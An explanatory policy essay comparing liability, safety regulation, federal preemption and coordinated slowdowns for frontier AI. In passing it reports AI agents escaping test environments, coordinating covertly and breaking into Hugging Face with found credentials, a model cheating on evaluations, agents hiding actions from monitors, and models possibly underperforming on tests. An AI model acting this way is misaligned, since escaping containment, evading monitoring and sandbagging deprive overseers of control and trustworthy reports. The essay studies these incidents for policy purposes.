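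Biological weapons are unusual because governments hold secret information about how the weapons work, which weakens the argument for leaving precautions to the developer. Liability would also be of little use after an attack, because the damages could be far more than the developer could pay. At $10 million per life, somewhat less than American agencies use, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion of harm, more than six times what Anthropic was worth in November.

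Shavell's tests conflict for escaped agents. The developer knows far more than any official about its own test environment, which favors liability, but the victim may never notice the intrusion, which favors regulation. The Australian government did not know about the intrusion on its Medicare site until OpenAI told it. A duty to tell victims about an escape would reduce this problem, and a containment rule would apply even to escapes that do too little damage to be worth a lawsuit.

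In a gradual loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer check or reverse them. Suppose a developer lets a model write its training code, then review that code, and then monitor other models. Each step may save time without injuring anyone. Nobody could then sue, and a test of the latest model may find nothing wrong. Shavell's comparison assumes that either the company or the regulator understands the risk well enough to choose precautions, and here neither does. Embedded evaluators could at least track how much of the work people still check. A rule could require a person to approve certain steps, but officials would have to guess which ones mattered.

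### The July break-in under each instrument

The Hugging Face break-in allows a more specific comparison of what each instrument might have changed if it had applied in July 2026. This comparison is analysis, not the finding of any investigator or court.

A containment rule would have required OpenAI to keep its agents offline and apart from one another, which it already intended to do. The rule would have helped only if someone had to check the isolation first, for example by spending a few days trying to escape with the same tools the agents had. An inspector might have found the shared infrastructure that the agents used, but OpenAI's own engineers had missed it.

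A duty to monitor the agents looks more promising. In a test where they should have exchanged no messages or files, they exchanged over 70,000 in about five days. An alarm could have stopped the test at the first message without recognizing an attack, but it would have had to watch the right channel.

A test before internal deployment could have warned OpenAI about the agents' behavior. In June, METR had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part in the attack, cheating unusually often. No law required stricter containment after that result. A law could have required closer supervision of any model that often cheats until its developer had fixed the problem. An outside examiner might also have noticed that some of the July tasks were impossible. But METR's test could not show what hundreds of agents would do together.

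The prospect of a damages claim could have prevented the break-in only by making OpenAI more careful, and negligence law already applied. The claim might also be small. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei as saying that the incident did little tangible damage. If Hugging Face spent $5 million on investigation and repairs, a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue would take in that much in about 40 minutes. A lawsuit might be more useful for the documents it uncovers than for the money, because OpenAI could have to reveal whether any employee had warned about the shared infrastructure and why nobody had built the check that the agents expected from the scorer.

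All three instruments could have missed the incident if it had gone slightly differently. Suppose the agents had set up their message board and planned the attack but never found the login credentials. Without any damage, nobody could have sued. The agents would not have broken a rule against entering other people's computers, and testing each model by itself would not have revealed the plan. A regulator would have heard about it only if OpenAI had noticed the board and the law had required companies to report near misses.

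### How rules and lawsuits support each other

Lawsuits can penalize failures that no rule covered. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. No statute required tugs to carry them, and few owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Under this precedent, arguing that every major laboratory has the same problem would be a weak defense for OpenAI in a negligence case.

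Rules and audits make lawsuits easier to win. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. A claimant who can show that a developer skipped a required inspection may then have to prove only that the inspection would have prevented the harm. An audit report can supply evidence that someone outside the company would otherwise lack.

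This gives developers a reason to want audits that find nothing. Aviation law deals with a similar problem by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a suit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators gathered. A register of AI incidents could follow the same principle, so that engineers could speculate freely about causes and victims could still find out what happened.

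Shavell argued in a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that liability can improve on even a well-designed rule. Regulators often cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, so they have to set one standard for all. Suppose spending $20 million on containment is worthwhile for each of two developers. Another $60 million would prevent $150 million of expected harm at the more dangerous one but only $10 million at the safer one.

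If the rule requires $80 million from both, the additional spending gains society $90 million at the dangerous developer and wastes $50 million at the safer one. If the rule requires only $20 million and both can still be sued, the dangerous developer will spend the extra $60 million as long as it expects to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm it causes. Society then gains the $90 million without wasting the $50 million. A lighter rule combined with liability can therefore do better than a strict rule alone, as long as meeting the rule does not shield a company from lawsuits.

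### Trading lawsuits for certification

A compliance defense offers that protection. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at Fathom as a fellow, proposed one of the most detailed versions in 2025. Developers could volunteer for certification by a government-licensed private body, which would set technical standards for safety and security and audit each developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer under tort law for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

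Ball defends this by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. If a swindler cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He argues that people can misuse a railroad in only so many ways, whereas intelligence underlies everything they do. Almost any misuse of AI would therefore be foreseeable, and developers could end up paying for much of the harm people do. He also expects claimants to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was most to blame.

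The comparison with an electric company works better for models with published weights than for models that developers run on their own servers. An electric company cannot see what its customers do with the current, and a developer that has published a model's weights is in much the same position. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can read requests and refuse them, and Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers should have.

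The main disagreement is over who should decide what counts as reasonable care. A careful developer already has a defense under negligence law. If the certification standard is at least as demanding as reasonable care, the shield mainly spares the developer legal fees and an unpredictable jury. A lower standard would also shield careless developers. Ball wants the standard to be higher, but yearly audits are too infrequent to maintain it well. As he points out, developers already update their models nearly every week, so a certificate could be about 50 updates old when an accident happens.

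His plan has safeguards against abuse. A developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a private certifier's license, all of its clients would lose their protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, officials might hesitate to revoke its license because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

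Ball would also keep liability for a developer's own use of its models. He wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should face tort liability". His shield would cover cyberattacks and biological attacks that outsiders carry out with a developer's model, so it probably would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Little would be lost by giving up lawsuits over biological weapons, because victims would rarely win them or collect enough, but more would be lost with ordinary cyberattacks, where suits have a better chance of working.

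Softer versions of the plan would reduce that drawback. Ball suggests limiting the full shield to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court could presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise, or the protection could disappear. The early version of California's SB 813 similarly offered developers a defense against injury and property damage claims if an approved private body had certified the model.

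Ball later proposed leaving liability law unchanged for now. He argues in *Be It Enacted*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that existing common law is likely to work well for at least the next few years. His proposal would impose transparency duties on frontier developers and bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years.

Amodei rejects the trade altogether. The second part of his essay, published on 30 November 2026, sets out five principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes them:

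1. Developers would assess a new model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
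5. Regulators would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

The essay treats liability as a separate requirement. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." This would avoid the problem in the two-developer example, because the more dangerous developer would still have a reason to exceed the legal minimum.

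Amodei, though, wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, not under strict liability, and he wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. Taken literally, his proposal could leave many victims of crime with little money. If a jury assigned 80 percent of the fault for a $100 million cyberattack to an untraceable hacker and 20 percent to the developer, the victim would collect $20 million. Some states would instead let the victim recover the full amount from the developer.

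Thezvi agrees with Amodei about liability but doubts that companies will take written risk assessments seriously. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping another policy that it regards as the real one. If he is right, letting companies use compliance as a defense against liability would be especially risky, because a company could earn that protection with the weaker document.

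### Would a federal law leave state lawsuits in place?

Most American tort law is state law, so a federal act that overrides state requirements can restrict lawsuits without mentioning them. The Supreme Court has reached opposite results for medical devices and prescription drugs. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled against a patient who sued over a balloon catheter that had burst inside him. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for the device, which regulators had approved, and the Court held that a duty imposed by a jury was such a requirement. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection keep her damages, although regulators had approved the drug's warning label. The federal drug law had no comparable clause for prescription medicines.

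Courts may block lawsuits even when a law explicitly preserves them. Under the federal car safety law, meeting a safety standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, which is close to what Amodei wants for AI. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still rejected a suit over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several ways of protecting passengers. An AI law that lets developers choose their own safeguards could block suits in the same way unless Congress states that choosing a permitted safeguard is no defense.

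The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would have overridden state frontier laws. The blogger thezvi objected in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that the framework would replace them with essentially nothing. The White House also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in the framework's recommendations on protecting children. In June, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

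That draft became the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A negligence suit over careless containment would probably have survived, since containment is not one of those areas. But a developer could have argued that a suit over its failure to warn the public amounted to a demand for more transparency.

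According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revised version would set a federal minimum and override only weaker state laws. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft Senate bill negotiated in September by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and the bill would have overridden state AI laws. No text was public at that point. A federal duty of care could help victims if it let them sue for a breach. But if only an agency could enforce it, and the bill also displaced state negligence law,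 victims would be worse off.

Supporters of a single federal law worry about conflicting requirements. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do so. He thought such conflicts were hardest on small businesses.

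Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

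In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress does not usually override state laws on a new technology without replacing them with a federal rule, and that differences among state laws are not usually enough to justify doing so. Federal action is most likely when supporters of regulation can make a deal with companies that fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one.

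The incoming Democratic majorities may need such a deal because, as the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out, President Trump could veto any bill. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. Preemption is the obvious thing to offer for those votes. Congress could give companies much of the uniformity they want by setting one reporting deadline and one audit format for the whole country. It could leave negligence law unchanged, because a duty to take reasonable care does not require a developer to file different paperwork in every state.

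## What could a joint slowdown do that these instruments cannot?

The case for a joint slowdown is strongest when a developer would like everyone to be careful but would lose too much by being careful alone. A game with two developers, A and B, shows how this happens. Each chooses to be fast or careful. The illustrative numbers show how well each does, counting its profits and its share of the danger.

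| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| A is fast | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 9 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 4 by being fast and 2 by being careful. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 4, although both would have had 6 if both had been careful. These numbers leave out harm to everyone else, so the public may lose more than the developers do.

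The two developers could agree to be careful, but each would still gain 3 by cheating. If they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to speed up if the other does. A cheater then gains 3 once but loses 2 in every later round, so it can expect a net loss if each round has more than a 60 percent chance of being followed by another. But if one round of automated AI research could produce a permanent lead, the honest developer might never get a chance to retaliate.

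A law can make care the better choice for each developer without any agreement between them. Suppose a developer expects to pay a penalty of 4 if it is fast. Against a careful rival, it would then get 5 by being fast and 6 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would get nothing by being fast and 2 by being careful. Any expected penalty above 3 has this effect, because 3 is the most that either developer could gain by being fast if there were no penalty. A penalty of 10 is enough if the chance of having to pay it is 40 percent (an expected 4) but not if it is 25 percent (an expected 2.5). At 2.5, each developer would prefer to be fast if its rival was careful and careful if its rival was fast, so one would probably race while the other held back.

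### When penalties fail

Suppose the law can penalize A but not B, perhaps because B is in another country. B will be fast, so A gets 0 by being fast and 2 by being careful. A is therefore careful, and B gets 9. The law has slowed one developer and left it worse off than in the race, while the other continues at full speed. An agreement would give each of them 6 if B kept it.

If nobody can detect a breach, the expected penalty is zero and both developers race. An agreement would also fail, because neither developer could tell whether the other was keeping it. A government therefore needs inspectors for either approach.

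The law has the most difficulty with dangers that come from the general pace of development. Suppose hospitals and software companies need a year to repair the weaknesses that each new generation of models can exploit. Two developers each wait a year between releases and pass every test, but their releases are six months apart, so the defenders face a new generation every six months and fall further behind. A court would find that neither developer had acted carelessly. Strict liability could make a developer pay for an attack that a victim traced to its model, but nobody could sue because the defenders had too little time.

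Amodei's case for pacing is partly that it would give researchers time to make models safer. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. Amodei believes that spending "an extra year or two" on making models behave as intended, before they reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much an extra year would reduce the risk.

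### Pausing when one model fails

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for a joint pause. If one developer's model failed a test, that developer would stop work on it and competitors would stop similar work. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and withhold related research.

This plan covers a case that rules based on individual fault do not. The other developers have done nothing wrong, but their models may be weeks away from the same dangerous ability. If the law tested each company separately, the others could continue until their own models failed, and the company that discovered the danger would fall behind by reporting it.

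The plan doesn't define how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause or how similar another model must be to fall under it, and both are difficult to define. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but they could have had very different thresholds in mind. By default, the plan also depends on the developers' goodwill, although Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programs and auditors with investigative powers. In the strongest version of their plan, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

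The incentives are also awkward. A leading developer that suspects a problem has a reason not to look hard for it, while a developer that is behind might welcome a failed test that stops the leader. A single auditor for the whole industry could examine every developer equally closely, but not if developers could choose a more lenient auditor. The plan also would not help the defenders in the example above, because no model in that example failed a test.

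### A speed limit set by the government

Besides mandatory testing, liability and conduct rules aimed at carelessness, a government could penalize fast development itself. This would slow every developer the law covered without requiring them to agree on anything, so it would avoid most of the antitrust problem. An agreement among companies could start sooner than a statute, but its members would have no comparable way to punish a company that cheated.

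The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published the most detailed set of options in *How to pace the US frontier*, about a week after the employees' July letter. The paper calls the options tentative, and the figures in the table are its examples.

| Limit | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause in improving frontier models | Whether all computing power serves outside customers | Developers can store up data and ideas for later |
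| At least 70 percent of computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | What each large computing job is for | It gains most of its time while models are less capable |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Whether a model's task counts as AI research | The boundary is unclear, especially for safety work |
| At most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk | Companies and officials can put pressure on the assessors |

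Under the second option, a developer with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for making its models more capable. The developer would have to publish its safety research, so any advance in capabilities that came from it would also help competitors. That would give the developer little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research, and auditors would not have to tell the two apart. But the developer could cheat by selling access to a partner that used the model to generate training data and then sold the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

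An age limit targets recursive self-improvement more directly. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. Under a nine-month limit, it could use only models two or three generations behind its newest for AI research. Under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation, it could use each new model for the last 30 to 60 days before the next one was ready. Companies would also lose little from an age limit if skeptics are right that AI will not greatly speed up AI research, because older models would then be nearly as useful for it.

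Only the risk limit would let a safer company move faster. But if three companies each ran the suggested risk of 1 percent a month, together they would have about a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The AI Futures Project offers the 1 percent limit as an example and calls it enormously high, but the example also assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed. The group warns that a hostile government could abuse risk estimates more easily than computing quotas, which apply equally to everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that Amodei's essay explains how to align AI but not the officials who would control it.

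None of these limits would let anyone measure speed from a distance. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missiles, which satellites could count. From the outside, a data center training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Auditors would therefore have to work inside the companies, and could compare their findings with a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A developer might train its models to do badly on the tests. To catch this, auditors could briefly train a model on the tested tasks and see whether its score jumped.

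The members of the AI Futures Project are confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be useful, but all want to try moderate limits now.

### What can American law do about foreign developers?

The United States can impose conditions on any company that sells models there, as the EU does with American developers. It could bar a Chinese company that refused an inspection from the American market, but it could not force the company to admit inspectors to a laboratory in China. Someone harmed by the company's model might be able to sue in an American court if the company did enough business in the United States. To collect, they would need to find assets there or persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment,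 and Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments. A developer that only publishes its weights for anyone to download may have no customers or assets in the United States.

The most common objection to an American limit on the pace of AI development is that only American developers could be penalized for breaking it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". On his figures, a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace.

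Chinese developers might not be able to keep up their current pace if American developers slowed down, because they save time by following them. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the present gap at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months without such help. The larger figure is based on an estimate that leading American developers have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project thinks that if American development stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up.

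Both estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone for some months and still be ahead. But they rest on thin evidence about how much distillation helps, and how much it helps may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defenses hold, Chinese developers will probably fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also slow them less because they will depend more on their own work.

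A bigger lead might not justify a slowdown either, if the United States always wants to be further ahead. The researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be to slow down safely, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer.

### Would China agree, and could anyone check?

Both governments have so far been unreceptive. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries did agree that month to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes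 enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control. They could still prevent misunderstandings.

Critics of a joint slowdown expect China to refuse or cheat because it is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A credible threat would act as a penalty on China and might make a deal workable.

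The New Indian Express describes a more hopeful possibility, from a model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both sides would rather pause, but each fears the other will cheat. The two-developer game fits this description if the danger of racing lowers the reward for outrunning a careful rival from 9 to 5. Each developer then prefers to be careful if it is confident that the other will be too, so reliable inspection would be enough without a penalty. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the other side sprints to overtake it. The article reports that this ends when the trailing country takes the danger more seriously, not when it has fewer chips. If so, showing Beijing the evidence from incidents could achieve more than export controls.

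AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspection is more practical than many people assume. It proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's laboratories instead of relying on the devices many skeptics want, which would verify a chip's work without revealing any secrets but do not yet work reliably. The inspectors would have physical access, and could read but not change the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could check the largest computing jobs for forbidden training runs, limit how long AI agents may do research without supervision, and measure how much a model improved in the later stages of its training.

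To look for hidden laboratories, they would compare the number of chips manufacturers had sold with the number each country declared. If a country had a million chips, a 5 percent error in that count could leave 50,000 unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 58 days. But they would use roughly 70 megawatts, which satellite images and electricity records might reveal.

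Inspectors would see trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little because spies can already steal most of them. That may be true, but a government whose policy is to protect its lead would be hard to persuade. Anthropic has not let even METR's embedded team see its model architecture, and it would be much less willing to show it to an official from a rival power. A forbidden line of research is also harder to recognize than a warhead, which is what inspectors counted under the arms control treaties that AI Frontiers cites as a precedent.

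### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026 without a pact. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The company said part of that pause was two weeks long. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

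OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it fixed the problems, so even a short pause can be useful when there are specific flaws to fix. But OpenAI alone decided when it had fixed enough. In a separate review, METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

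Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to give it time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Except in safety work, it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones.

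Neither company is known to have published what its pauses cost. As a rough illustration, if a new model would add 20 percent to the sales of a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, a six-week delay would cost it about $1.5 billion in sales. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although the same essay asked Congress to restrain Anthropic's competitors.

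These pauses support Sacks's claim that a developer can slow down without anyone's permission, but they were short. Anthropic's lasted six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The year or two he wants is roughly nine to 17 times as long. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Anthropic. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because its pauses followed failures that had exposed it to investigations and lawsuits. These pauses do not suggest that a company would wait a year because of a danger that its competitors were also creating.

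### Is slowing down worth it?

A slowdown delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster progress would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. Counting lives alone, the delay would still be worthwhile if it removed more than a one-in-8,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people.

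As The New Indian Express points out, such calculations can justify any pause if the estimated catastrophe is large enough, and the people who want the pause supply the estimate. Some experts doubt that the main danger is close. Commenting on Anthropic's warnings about recursive self-improvement, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don’t really see the cause for concern." Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

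A long slowdown could also make people who have never used a chatbot lose money, since Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Many Americans might accept that. In an Associated Press-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, though the poll didn't measure what they would give up to slow it.

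Developers might also waste the time. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", and more months of inadequate work may not help much. A long pause could also make the next stage more dangerous. If companies kept buying chips but could not use them to improve their models, they would have a large stock when the limit ended, and capabilities could then jump faster than before. The AI Futures Project sees this as a particular risk of international agreements that last for years. Its quota for published safety research is meant to make developers use the time well. An auditor could confirm that a company had used a quarter of its computing power for such research, but would find it much harder to tell whether the next model was safer as a result.
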